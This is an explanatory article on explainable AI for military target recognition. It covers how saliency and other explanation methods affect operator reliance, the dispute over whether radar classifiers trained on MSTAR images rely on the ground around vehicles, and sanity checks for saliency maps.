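# Explainable AI for military target recognition and whether it helps operators

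## Target recognition, explanations and how to tell whether they help

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects objects of military interest in sensor data and assigns them a class. Armed forces want it because their sensors collect more data than analysts can look at. Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues at the defence contractor Raytheon describe a typical arrangement in *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*. Algorithms first search the feeds and flag possible targets. Human analysts then decide whether the evidence supports each label before they nominate a target. Many classifiers in use today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples, and no analyst can follow their inner calculations.

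In this field, an explanation is any output beyond the label and its confidence that is meant to show why the model gave that label. It is intended to help the analyst catch the system's mistakes, but it may just make the analyst slower and more trusting of the system.

### From sensor data to a label

Detection finds the places in a scene where an object may be. Classification puts the object in a category, such as tank, truck or ship, and identification narrows that to a particular type, such as a T-72 tank. Writers draw the lines between these tasks in different places. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, trace radar ATR to a design that Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, proposed in 1993. The first stage quickly discards empty background, the second looks more closely to separate real targets from natural clutter, and the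 last assigns the category and sometimes the exact model, such as a Boeing 737 or an Airbus A330. Zhou and colleagues count everything before the last stage as detection. If the software misses an object during detection, it never labels that object, so an explanation of its labels can't help an operator find it.

In daylight and clear weather, optical cameras give pictures that an analyst can check by eye. Infrared cameras record heat, so they work at night, but the objects are often small and the background cluttered. The detector in *YOLOatr* (2025) addresses this problem. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes along a flight path into an image, and it works at night and through cloud. The image does not look like a photograph, and Zhou and colleagues list grainy speckle, geometric distortion and the complicated scattering of microwaves among the reasons people find it hard to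 read. Sonar builds images from sound, and navies use it to look for mines on the seabed. Radio receivers pick up transmissions and give no natural picture, so the classifier sorts the emitters by signal properties such as frequency and pulse timing.

The sensor also affects how easily an operator can judge an explanation. An overlay on a photograph can mark a gun barrel, but on a SAR image it marks a cluster of bright dots. An operator who struggles to read the dots will struggle to judge the overlay.

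Whatever the sensor, the last step of a neural classifier is usually much the same. The network computes a raw score *z* for every class on its list, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

*p*(class *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If a classifier gives an image raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for tank, truck and howitzer, it converts them to 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the operator's screen shows "tank, 94%". That confidence score measures how far the raw score for "tank" exceeded those for the other classes on the list. It doesn't show which part of the image produced the lead, which could be the turret or the tracks in the mud behind the vehicle. It also isn't a reliable probability that the label is correct, unless someone has compared such scores with outcomes on similar images. Because the converted scores must add up to one, a vehicle of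 a type missing from the list still gets a confidence score for each listed class, and one of those scores may be high.

### Kinds of explanation

Most explanations in target recognition belong to one of three families.

- A saliency map is an overlay that marks the parts of an input that supposedly mattered for the label. On a satellite picture of an aircraft it might colour the wings and the engines.
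- An example-based explanation shows stored cases that resemble the input or typify the predicted class. An operator who gets the label "T-72" would see known T-72s next to the new image and could compare them.
- A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the label. It might show that the same vehicle with a shorter barrel would have come out as a troop carrier.

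All three are commonly post-hoc, which means that software computes them after the fact for a model that was not designed to explain itself. This suits military buyers because recognition algorithms change constantly and may be proprietary, and Stramandinoli and colleagues therefore favour methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs. Their prototype used a second network as a stand-in for the closed model. They trained it to count the engines on aircraft in satellite images, then drew saliency maps for it. Some maps highlighted the wings, tail and engines. Others highlighted seemingly irrelevant features, or areas at the edge of the image that barely overlapped with the aircraft. Even a flawless map would have described the stand-in, while an operator in the field would be acting on the closed model's label.

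The alternative is to build a system that is readable from the start. Fraunhofer IOSB's *RecceMan®*, an identification aid that the German armed forces have used since 2010, is about as readable as such software can be. The analyst enters the features he or she recognises in an image, and after each entry the program moves the objects that still fit to the top of its list. Every change in the ranking can be traced to a feature the analyst entered. The drawback is that the analyst does all the looking, which is the work ATR is supposed to take over.

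Learned models that their designers describe as readable fall somewhere in between, and the description needs checking. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat "inherently interpretable" as an unproven claim until someone has tested it. Their example is attention, a mechanism by which a network weights parts of its input. Researchers took these weights as a direct view of the model's reasoning until later work cast doubt on that.

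### Who needs the explanation

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that it makes no sense to call a system interpretable without saying who it is interpretable to. In one of their scenarios, a classifier helps to find and recognise the target of a military operation to kill or capture someone.

The developer wants to know why the model fails, to improve it, and can inspect its internals and spend hours on one error. A tester works before deployment and must judge how the system will behave on new inputs, so a good explanation of one image is of little use. The operator must accept or reject a label for one image, perhaps with little time. Tomsett and colleagues split this role between the analyst who runs the system and the commander who gives the order. An investigator, in their scenario a member of a tribunal, reviews a past decision. This requires a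 system that stored its explanations at the time or can regenerate exactly what it showed then, and regenerating them takes more resources if the model keeps learning in service. Tomsett and colleagues also give a role to the target, who wants to avoid recognition and could use a leaked explanation as a guide to camouflage.

Early research on explainable AI focused mostly on developers. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), researchers built many explanation methods without a particular use in mind or mainly to help developers inspect models, so it is unclear how well these methods suit end users. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues at Lincoln Laboratory found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128, or 0.7%, tested the explanations with people. Their search relied on words in titles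 and abstracts, so it must have missed some of these tests, but they note that even ten times as many would bring the figure to only 7%. Many of the tests they found only asked people whether the method seemed explainable.

### Looking right and being right

Such questions measure plausibility, which is how right an explanation looks to a person. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg separate the two with a hypothetical text classifier whose explanations highlight random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. The highlighting is not faithful, because it has nothing to do with how the model reached the answer. Users still do better with the highlighting, because the sensible-looking explanations come with the correct answers.

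Better decisions do not prove that an explanation is faithful, and an explanation that looks wrong may still be faithful. When a saliency map highlights the edge of the picture instead of the aircraft, the method may have failed, or the map may accurately show that the network relied on the wrong thing. Nobody can tell which by looking at the map. The dangerous case is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, such as an overlay that sits on the turret when the network based its label on something else. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case for a judge who consults software that predicts reoffending, because the judge takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. An operator who has to approve a strike faces the same problem.

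### What to measure

Experiments on whether explanations help operators should measure the operators' decisions. Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. An experiment has to count these two errors separately, because anything that makes operators accept more outputs, whether right or wrong, will reduce underreliance but increase overreliance.

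If an operator already thinks the vehicle is a tank and the system labels it "tank", accepting the label shows agreement but reveals little about reliance. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) had people decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. Researchers can then measure reliance more precisely, by how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice and how often people who started out right held firm against wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used both measures. People who saw examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw feature-based explanations (the family that includes saliency maps). They also held firm against wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation, by between 1 and 25%.

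Raees and Papangelis list both example-based and feature-based explanations as having had no effect on appropriate reliance, though each entry is based on only a handful of studies. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so the results may not carry over to trained image analysts.

Workload is the mental effort a task demands. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, response times or physiological signals such as heart rate. An explanation gives the operator one more thing to look at, so although it could raise accuracy slightly, it may not be worth the extra effort for someone with forty images waiting. Low workload can also mean that the operator is accepting the system's outputs without checking them.

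A trust rating does not show whether someone accepted the right labels and rejected the wrong ones, or how much effort that took. The questionnaire in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) is typical. People rate their agreement with statements such as "I trust the AI" and "I can depend on the AI" on a seven-point scale. These items measure an attitude to the system as a whole, and none concerns a particular label or effort. Raees and Papangelis add that attitude and behaviour can differ, because people may put high trust in a system that agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have to. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, did allow for this in the stated aim of its explainable-AI program. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) give that aim as systems that users can understand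 and *appropriately* trust.

### An invented example

In this example with made-up numbers, a system labels images as tank or not tank and is right on 80 of every 100. Without explanations, operators accept 80% of its right labels and 50% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right labels and 80% of the wrong ones. Since there are only two classes, an operator who rejects a wrong label ends up with the right one, so the team's score is the number of right labels accepted plus wrong labels rejected.

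| System right on | Explanations | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | no | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| 80 of 100 | yes | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| 60 of 100 | no | 48 | 20 | 68 |
| 60 of 100 | yes | 57 | 8 | 65 |

In a trial in the original terrain, explanations would raise the team's accuracy by six points. The unit then moves to new terrain, where the system is right on only 60 images in 100. If the operators keep their habits, explanations now lower the team's accuracy by three points, because they raise trust in the system by as much as before.

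If *p* is the share of the system's labels that are right, *a* the share of right labels that operators accept and *b* the share of wrong labels they accept, the team's accuracy is *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *b*). Here explanations raise *a* by 0.15 and *b* by 0.30, so they improve the team's accuracy only when the system is right more than two thirds of the time.

In the first terrain, explanations raised operators' scores but made them worse at telling right labels from wrong ones. Operators were 30 percentage points more likely to accept a right label than a wrong one without explanations, but only 15 points more likely with them. Their scores rose because they accepted more labels, both right and wrong. With explanations they scored 80, the same score they would have got by accepting every label.

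Recording only how often people accept a system's output does not show whether explanations help them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates that if a system is right two thirds of the time and its users follow it two thirds of the time, the team's accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which outputs the users follow.

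Real data can show the same pattern in a milder form. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right on 75% of the listings. The plainest of the four displays showed only the system's verdict. The richest added separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with written reasons for every verdict. People followed 67.8% of right advice with the plainest display and 77.4% with the richest, but the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, still below the 75% they would have scored by always following the system. The differences in how people handled wrong advice across the four displays could be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that richer displays did not help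 people spot errors than that they made people worse at it.

With these rates in the formula, the richest display beats the plainest as long as the system is right more than about 47% of the time, a much lower threshold than in the invented case. But pricing used cars is very different from reconnaissance, and trained analysts would have their own rates. A unit would also need to know *p* for the place where it is operating, and in new terrain it usually won't.

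## Does a radar classifier use the vehicle or the ground around it?

A classifier that has learned to recognise the ground instead of the vehicle can score very well in testing and then fail when the vehicles move elsewhere. Most research on radar ATR uses a set of images in which networks can easily make this mistake and testers can easily miss it. Researchers have used saliency maps and related methods to check whether networks make it, and have reached opposite conclusions.

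### The MSTAR images

Sandia National Laboratories collected the MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) images in the 1990s in a DARPA and US Air Force program. The standard version has ten vehicles: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70 armoured vehicles, the 2S1 self-propelled gun, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. Each image, or chip, is 128 pixels on a side and has one vehicle at its centre, surrounded by ground. The chips show each vehicle from every side.

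Researchers usually train on 2,747 image chips taken with the radar looking down at 17° and test on 2,425 taken at 15°. According to *Keeping an Eye on artificial Intelligence*, from the German radar research institute Fraunhofer FHR, the two sets come from two flights over a field, and the vehicles stayed in place between flights. If a tree stood next to a tank on the first flight, it was also there on the second, so a network could identify the tank by the tree and still pass the test.

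A SAR chip has three regions. The target is the bright cluster of dots where metal surfaces and corners send the radar's energy back. The shadow is the dark area behind the vehicle, where it blocked the beam, and holds information about the vehicle's height and shape. Clutter is everything else, which in MSTAR is mostly the speckled return from grass.

All ten vehicles stood on flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the grass change how it reflects radar. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured the brightness of the ground around each vehicle in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*. In the training chips, the mean brightness is 0.215 around the BTR-70 and 0.084 around the ZSU-23-4. In the test chips, it is 0.211 and 0.077. Ranking the ten vehicles by ground brightness gives the same order in both sets. The brightness of the grass is therefore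 a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in this dataset but has no reliable connection with the vehicle.

Part of the difference may come from the vehicles themselves. The tool that converts the raw data into ordinary images rescales brightness to a fixed range, so a vehicle with a very strong reflection could make the grass around it look darker. A network that used this darkening would be indirectly measuring the vehicle's reflection, but the cue would still fail when the vehicle was on wet soil or concrete.

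### How the saliency methods work

Grad-CAM looks inside the network. A convolutional network scans an image with many small filters, and each filter produces a feature map, which is a grid of numbers recording where its pattern occurred. Let *A*ᵏ be the feature map of filter *k* in the last convolutional layer, and let *y* be the network's raw score for the class in question. Grad-CAM calculates how much *y* would change if each of the map's *Z* cells rose slightly, and takes the average:

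*w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

*L* = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ᵏ)

Finally, software stretches the small grid *L* to the size of the image and colours it in. The resulting map is coarse. The standard ResNet-18, a common network, shrinks a 128 × 128 chip to a 4 × 4 grid by its last layer, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. A square that size can hold a good part of a vehicle and the grass beside it.

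Occlusion needs only the network's inputs and outputs. It covers one patch of the image, records how far the score drops, moves the patch and repeats:

importance of patch *u* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *u* covered)

RISE covers many random parts of the image at once. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *C-RISE*, applied it to MSTAR with 2,000 random masks per chip. They drew each mask as a coarse 8 × 8 grid in which every cell had an even chance of being open, then enlarged it smoothly to the size of the chip. If *M*ᵢ(*λ*) is 1 when mask *i* leaves pixel *λ* visible and 0 when it hides it, the importance of the pixel is

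*S*(*λ*) ≈ Σᵢ *f*(*x* ∘ *M*ᵢ) *M*ᵢ(*λ*) / (*N* · E[*M*])

where *x* ∘ *M*ᵢ is the masked image, *N* is the number of masks and E[*M*] is the average share of the image left visible. In words, *S*(*λ*) is the network's average score over the masks that leave the pixel visible. A pixel that makes no difference at all therefore gets the overall average score and not zero, which leaves a haze over the whole map.

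C-RISE is Zhu and colleagues' version of RISE for radar. It blurs the hidden parts of the image instead of blacking them out, because the sharp edges of black patches can change the network's answer. It sorts the masks into four groups by the scores the network gives each masked image for all ten classes. Within each group, it adds up the masks, weighting each by the score for the predicted class. It then weights each group's sum by how much that sum raises the predicted class's score above that of a blank image, and adds the four weighted sums together.

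LIME divides the image into patches and switches random combinations of them off. It then fits a simple formula to the network's scores on these altered images, choosing the weights *w* that minimise

Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *w*₀ − Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ]²

Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if patch *i* is on and 0 if it is off, and π(*z*) gives more weight to images close to the original. The weight *w*ᵢ is the importance of patch *i*. In *LIME-Assisted Automatic Target Recognition with SAR Images*, Oveis, Giusti and colleagues (2023) turned LIME's output into a single number that an operator could read next to the confidence score. They also used LIME to study how background correlations affect recognition on MSTAR.

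Every method that hides part of an image has to fill the gap with something. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which tested five methods on three sets of satellite and aerial images, found that the results of occlusion and LIME depend heavily on the filler. Black, the usual filler, is a particular problem in SAR because shadows are already nearly black, so hiding a shadow changes the chip very little and hiding a vehicle leaves what looks like another shadow.

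### Dividing a score among target, shadow and clutter

Shapley values come from game theory, where they are a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are parts of an image, and the winnings are the network's score for the correct class. Let *v*(*S*) be that score when only the parts in the set *S* are visible. With *n* parts in all, the Shapley value of part *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

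where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The bracket is the amount that part *i* adds to the parts already visible, and the fraction in front makes the whole expression an average over every order in which someone could uncover the parts. The number of sets doubles with each extra part, so nobody can do this exactly for thousands of pixels. SHAP is a family of methods that approximate it. With only three regions there are just eight sets, and the exact calculation is easy.

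Suppose a network gives a chip of a T-72 these raw scores for "T-72":

| Visible regions | Raw score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Target | 4 |
| Shadow | 1 |
| Clutter | 2 |
| Target and shadow | 5 |
| Target and clutter | 8 |
| Shadow and clutter | 4 |
| All three | 10 |

Uncovering the clutter adds 2 points to the classifier's score if the other regions are hidden, 4 if only the target is visible, 3 if only the shadow is, and 5 if both are. The three regions can be uncovered in six orders. Clutter comes first in two of them, last in two, second after the target in one, and second after the shadow in one. Its Shapley value is the average of what it adds across the six orders, (2×2 + 4 + 3 + 2×5)/6 = 3.5. The same calculation gives 5 for the target and 1.5 for the shadow. The three values add up to 10, so clutter accounts for 35% of the score.

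Simpler measurements would give different answers for the same network. Covering only the clutter lowers the score by 5, while showing the clutter alone gives a score of 2. These differ because regions can score higher together than the sum of their separate scores. The target scores 4 alone and the clutter scores 2, but together they score 8, so 2 of those points exist only when the vehicle and its usual ground appear together.

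### Two opposite findings

Li and colleagues cite results going back to 2005 in which classifiers identified the class of MSTAR vehicles better than chance from patches of ground that contained no vehicle. The ground therefore carries information about the class, but a network trained on whole image chips might still ignore it if the vehicle is much more informative.

In *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP*, Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022) trained a network on MSTAR, used Grad-CAM maps to see which areas of each chip it relied on, and then examined it further with LIME and SHAP. They concluded that the network classifies only on the basis of the target and that "the clutter plays no role in it". Their institute, Fraunhofer FHR, reports the same result in its own account of its work on MSTAR, saying that the saliency maps fell on the vehicles and not the background.

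Li and colleagues found that clutter played a large role in every network they measured. For eight networks, three of which other researchers had designed for or adapted to SAR, they calculated Shapley values for the three regions as in the example above, but filled hidden regions with faint random noise instead of black. They then repeated the experiment after changing the brightness of the ground in each chip so that it no longer indicated the class. For every chip, they drew a random target-to-ground brightness ratio between 11 and 14 decibels and scaled the ground to match. For example, a BTR-70 chip with a ratio of 9.3 decibels that was assigned a new ratio of 12.3 would have its ground darkened by about 29%.

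| Network | Clutter share | Target share | Shadow share | Test accuracy | Clutter share, brightness cue removed | Test accuracy, brightness cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 36% | 45% | 20% | 95.7% | 7% | 90.3% |
| AM-CNN | 27% | 53% | 20% | 97.2% | 11% | 90.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 31% | 41% | 28% | 92.8% | 24% | 77.6% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 33% | 38% | 29% | 93.1% | 24% | 83.1% |
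| MVGGNet | 34% | 33% | 33% | 95.8% | 23% | 90.8% |
| ResNet34 | 39% | 35% | 26% | 95.8% | 37% | 86.5% |
| ResNet50 | 38% | 36% | 26% | 98.0% | 36% | 93.3% |
| ConvNeXtTiny | 50% | 27% | 23% | 98.2% | 45% | 95.2% |

In half of the eight networks, clutter contributed more than the vehicle did. ConvNeXtTiny, the network with the best test accuracy, also had the largest clutter share. Standard test results can't reveal this reliance on clutter, because the test chips have the same ground as the training chips. In seven of the networks, target and clutter also reinforced each other more than any other pair of regions. In A-ConvNet, the target region counted against the right answer for the four vehicles that stood out least from their ground, so replacing those vehicles with noise helped the network classify them correctly.

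Removing the brightness cue reduced A-ConvNet's clutter share to 7% but barely changed the share for the three largest networks. The procedure leaves the texture of the grass intact, and Li and colleagues suggest that large networks have the capacity to memorise it. This is plausible, but the largest networks, unlike the small ones, also started from weights learned on ordinary photographs, so size may not be the cause.

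An earlier experiment had pointed to the same conclusion. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2020) took AlexNet, an older network pretrained on photographs, and trained it further on MSTAR until it reached 98.2% accuracy. They blacked out the target, shadow and clutter in every combination and counted how many chips the network still classified correctly. The shadow mattered least. Black is a poor filler for shadows, so that result would be weak on its own, but Li and colleagues used noise and also found that the shadow had the smallest share in all eight of their networks. According to Li and colleagues, removing the vehicle made no difference to the recognition rate for some classes in Belloni's experiment.

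### What could explain the disagreement

The two sides measured different things. A saliency map shows where importance is concentrated, whereas Li and colleagues added up importance over a whole region. Suppose a vehicle covers 1,000 pixels of a chip and the ground covers 14,000, and each vehicle pixel has an importance of 1 and each ground pixel 0.04. On a coloured overlay, the vehicle looks bright and the ground looks blank, because 4% of the maximum is almost invisible, so an analyst would conclude that the ground plays no role. But the ground's importance adds up to 560 and the vehicle's to 1,000, so the ground accounts for 36% of the total.

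Methods that hide small patches have a related weakness. Grass looks much the same all over a chip, whereas a turret has no duplicate, so if you cover one piece of grass, the network can still get the brightness and texture from the rest. The score hardly changes, and the map gives that piece almost no importance. The same happens for every other piece of grass, although covering all of it at once might change the label. When Belloni and colleagues slid a black square of 11 × 11 pixels across the chips, the top of the vehicle and the side facing the radar stood out, but when they blacked out whole regions, clutter mattered too.

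Even so, saliency maps of MSTAR networks don't always concentrate on the vehicle. Zhu and colleagues tested an AlexNet with 97.6% accuracy. They drew a box around the vehicle in every test chip and calculated how much of each map's total fell inside it. The average was 48% for Grad-CAM, 37% for RISE and 51% for C-RISE. Some of the rest must be shadow, some is blur from stretching a coarse grid, and for RISE some is haze that the formula produces. The figures therefore don't isolate clutter, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that saliency maps of MSTAR networks simply highlight the target.

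The share of RISE's total that fell inside the box varied widely by vehicle. It was 9% for the BTR-70, 10% for the BTR-60, 52% for the ZSU-23-4 and 64% for the D7. In Li and colleagues' measurements, the BTR-70 and BTR-60 are among the four vehicles that stand out least from their ground, and the D7 and ZSU-23-4 are the two that stand out most. The networks were different, so the match could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if networks rely on the ground when the vehicle barely stands out from it.

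Zhu and colleagues treat a higher share of saliency inside the box as a sign of a better method. This assumes that the network uses the vehicle, which is the point in dispute. If a network relied on grass, a faithful map would score badly, while a method that always highlighted the brightest object in the chip would score well because its maps look plausible. The methods also give different results for the same network and chips. For the D7, Grad-CAM put 38% of its total inside the box, and a close variant called Grad-CAM++ put 62%.

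The choice of network also matters. Fein-Ashley, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, used Grad-CAM, as Panati and colleagues did, but got different results. On a plain ResNet-18, the maps highlighted areas outside the vehicle or only parts of it. When they added attention modules, which weight parts of the input, the maps covered the whole vehicle and a little of the ground. They show maps for only four chips and judge them by eye, so this is weak evidence that attention fixes the problem. The best module raised accuracy from 97.3% to 97.7%, about ten more chips out of 2,425. The gain was larger when they added noise to every pixel, from 95.3% to 96.6%, but this doesn't test what happens on different ground.

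Grad-CAM maps may also be unstable on radar images. *Explainable analysis of Deep Learning Methods* (2022) compared eight methods on SAR images of cities. Small changes to the input altered the Grad-CAM maps more than those of any other method, and about 25 times as much as they altered the occlusion maps.

Differences in training and image preparation could also explain some of the conflict. A tight crop around the vehicle removes most of the clutter. Li and colleagues found that a contrast adjustment in the official conversion tool reduced A-ConvNet's use of clutter, and that the network's clutter share fell to 7% without the brightness cue. So a network trained on MSTAR can use the ground very little, and Panati and colleagues' network may have done so. But a network with an ordinary setup probably does use the ground, since all eight of Li and colleagues' networks did.

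Their 27 to 50% is only a rough estimate, however. They separated target from clutter using outlines computed from 3D models of the vehicles, which don't always match the radar image, so some of the vehicle's own echo may have counted as clutter. They also measured the raw score for the correct class. If clutter raised the raw scores of all ten classes equally, it would get a large Shapley value without affecting the label, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The networks' test accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points when only the brightness of the ground was changed, which is better evidence that the ground affected their labels as well as their scores.

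The dispute matters to an operator because both sides could be describing the same kind of network. A classifier whose heatmap highlights the turret could still get a third of its score from the grass, and it might do worse on sand.

### Building radar physics into the model

Some researchers have tried to make the network itself readable by constructing it from the physics of radar. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *EMWaveNet*, a different group from the one that measured clutter, built a network that treats the SAR image as a wave. Most classifiers use only the brightness of each pixel. EMWaveNet also uses the phase, which records where in its cycle the returning wave was. Each layer calculates how the wave would spread over a distance *d* through empty space, then adjusts its strength and phase at every point:

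*U*′ = *F*⁻¹{*F*[*U*] · exp[j*kd*(1 − *λ*²(*f*ₓ² + *f*ᵧ²)/2)]} · *a* · exp(j*kφ*)

*U* is the incoming wave, *F* is the Fourier transform (which splits the wave into spatial frequencies *f*ₓ and *f*ᵧ), *λ* is the wavelength and *k* is 2π/*λ*. The network learns only the adjustments *a* and *φ*. The final layer has ten regions, one for each vehicle, and the label is the vehicle whose region collects the most energy. During training, the network learns to direct the energy of a T-72 chip into the T-72 region.

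Li, Zhang and colleagues tested a classifier with 1.3 million parameters that got 99.58% of MSTAR chips right. The ResNet-18 in the same comparison had 11.7 million parameters and got 99.37%. The test was easier than the usual one because the training and test chips both came from the 17° set. The ground was also the same in training and testing. The test had 547 chips, so each percentage point is about five chips.

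EMWaveNet simulates a wave travelling through an imaginary space after the radar has formed the image. Every parameter has a physical meaning, as its designers say, but that meaning concerns the simulated wave, and no parameter corresponds to a turret or a gun barrel. An operator who watches energy gather in the region for "T-72" learns only that the network favours that label, which the confidence score already showed. Nothing in the design prevents the network from using the texture of grass to direct the energy.

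In a more useful test, Li, Zhang and colleagues laid real radar echoes from forest over the chips. When the forest signal was as strong as the original, EMWaveNet classified 66.6% correctly, compared with 43.2% for the best of five other networks that use phase. When the forest signal was ten times weaker, the gap almost vanished, at 95.8% against 95.7%. The test shows that accuracy above 99% on standard chips is a poor guide to performance under trees, but it can't separate out the loss caused by unfamiliar surroundings, because the forest signal covered the vehicles as well as the ground.

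Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR*, start from the shapes on the vehicle. At radar frequencies, an object's echo is roughly the sum of the echoes of a few simple shapes, called scattering centres. Two plates meeting at a right angle, three plates forming a corner, a cylinder and a sphere all reflect differently. The method fits scattering centres to each chip and sorts them into groups, usually six. It then trains a network so that its internal features split into parts that match these groups, and a single final layer computes a weighted sum of the parts. In principle, an analyst could see that the label "T-72" came mostly from right-angled plates and a little from cylinders.

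This is closer to something an analyst could check against a picture of a tank. The method scored 99.96% on MSTAR with 220 training chips per vehicle and 80.7% with only five. Wang and colleagues call it interpretable because the parts reproduce the network's features with little error and chips of the same vehicle yield similar parts. Neither check shows that the parts come from the vehicle. A bright patch of ground in every BTR-70 chip would also yield similar parts if the fitting step picked it up. The final weights are easy to read, but the features they multiply come from an ordinary deep network.

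### Newer datasets

Wang and colleagues also tested their method on three sets of satellite images, which were some of the data SAR researchers had beyond MSTAR in 2025. OpenSARShip has 11,346 chips of 17 types of ship, and FUSAR-Ship has more than 5,000 chips from over 100 scenes. SAR-AIRcraft has 16,463 aircraft at three airports, including Boeing 737s and Airbus A330s. These sets have more varied scenes than MSTAR, and recognition is harder. On six types of ship from OpenSARShip, with 200 training chips for each, the method got 85.1% right overall but misidentified all 165 general cargo ships in the test. Its accuracy of nearly 100% on MSTAR was therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on other targets.

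None of the three has armoured vehicles. Fein-Ashley and colleagues cite the scarcity of public SAR sets with a single target in each image as a reason for using MSTAR alone. More scenes should weaken the link between a class and its background but won't necessarily remove it. If one type of airliner parks mostly at one of the three airports, its chips will share the same tarmac and neighbouring buildings, and a network could learn those instead of the aircraft.

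## Tests of whether a saliency map reflects the model

Both sides of the MSTAR dispute have to trust their measuring tools, but some kinds of saliency map barely depend on the network they are meant to explain. Such a map could highlight the vehicle even if the network had relied on other parts of the image. Researchers can check for this by damaging the network, altering the image or requesting the map for a different label.

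### Scrambling the network

A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should change when someone destroys that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back to the first. After each step they redrew the map and compared it with the original, by eye and with measures such as the correlation between the two maps' pixel rankings. The process took 17 steps on Inception v3, a large network that classifies photographs.

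In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled "2", and trained small networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images these networks did no better than guessing. Their saliency maps should therefore differ from those of networks that learned the true labels.

Gradient maps, the simplest kind, passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM. A gradient map shows ∂*S*/∂*x*, which is how much the class score *S* would change if pixel *x* changed slightly. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. This method calculates the gradient layer by layer from the output back to the image and sets negative values to zero along the way. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also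 failed.

Integrated Gradients was a mixed case. It takes a blank baseline image *x̄*, averages the gradient over a series of images between the baseline and the real one, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

importance = (*x* − *x̄*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x̄* + *α*(*x* − *x̄*))/∂*x* d*α*

Scrambling just the top layers of the network randomised the signs of the map's values, and their correlation with the original map fell to about zero. But a display of only the size of each value still showed the outline of a bird after several more layers were scrambled. Maps from networks trained on shuffled labels also kept the shape of the digit, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake them for legitimate ones.

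The outline survives because the method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Suppose the baseline is black, a vehicle pixel in a SAR chip has the value 0.8 and a grass pixel has the value 0.1. If a scrambled network has gradients of about the same size at both, the vehicle pixel gets about eight times the importance, even though the network can no longer recognise any vehicle.

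Edges can also appear on a saliency map without any learning. In a network with a single layer of filters, the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the filter positions around it respond. The pattern of responses is the same across an even surface but changes at an edge, so the edge appears on the map. Adebayo and colleagues compared several saliency maps with the output of an edge detector and found that some looked strikingly similar, although an edge detector is just an untrained filter that marks sharp changes in brightness.

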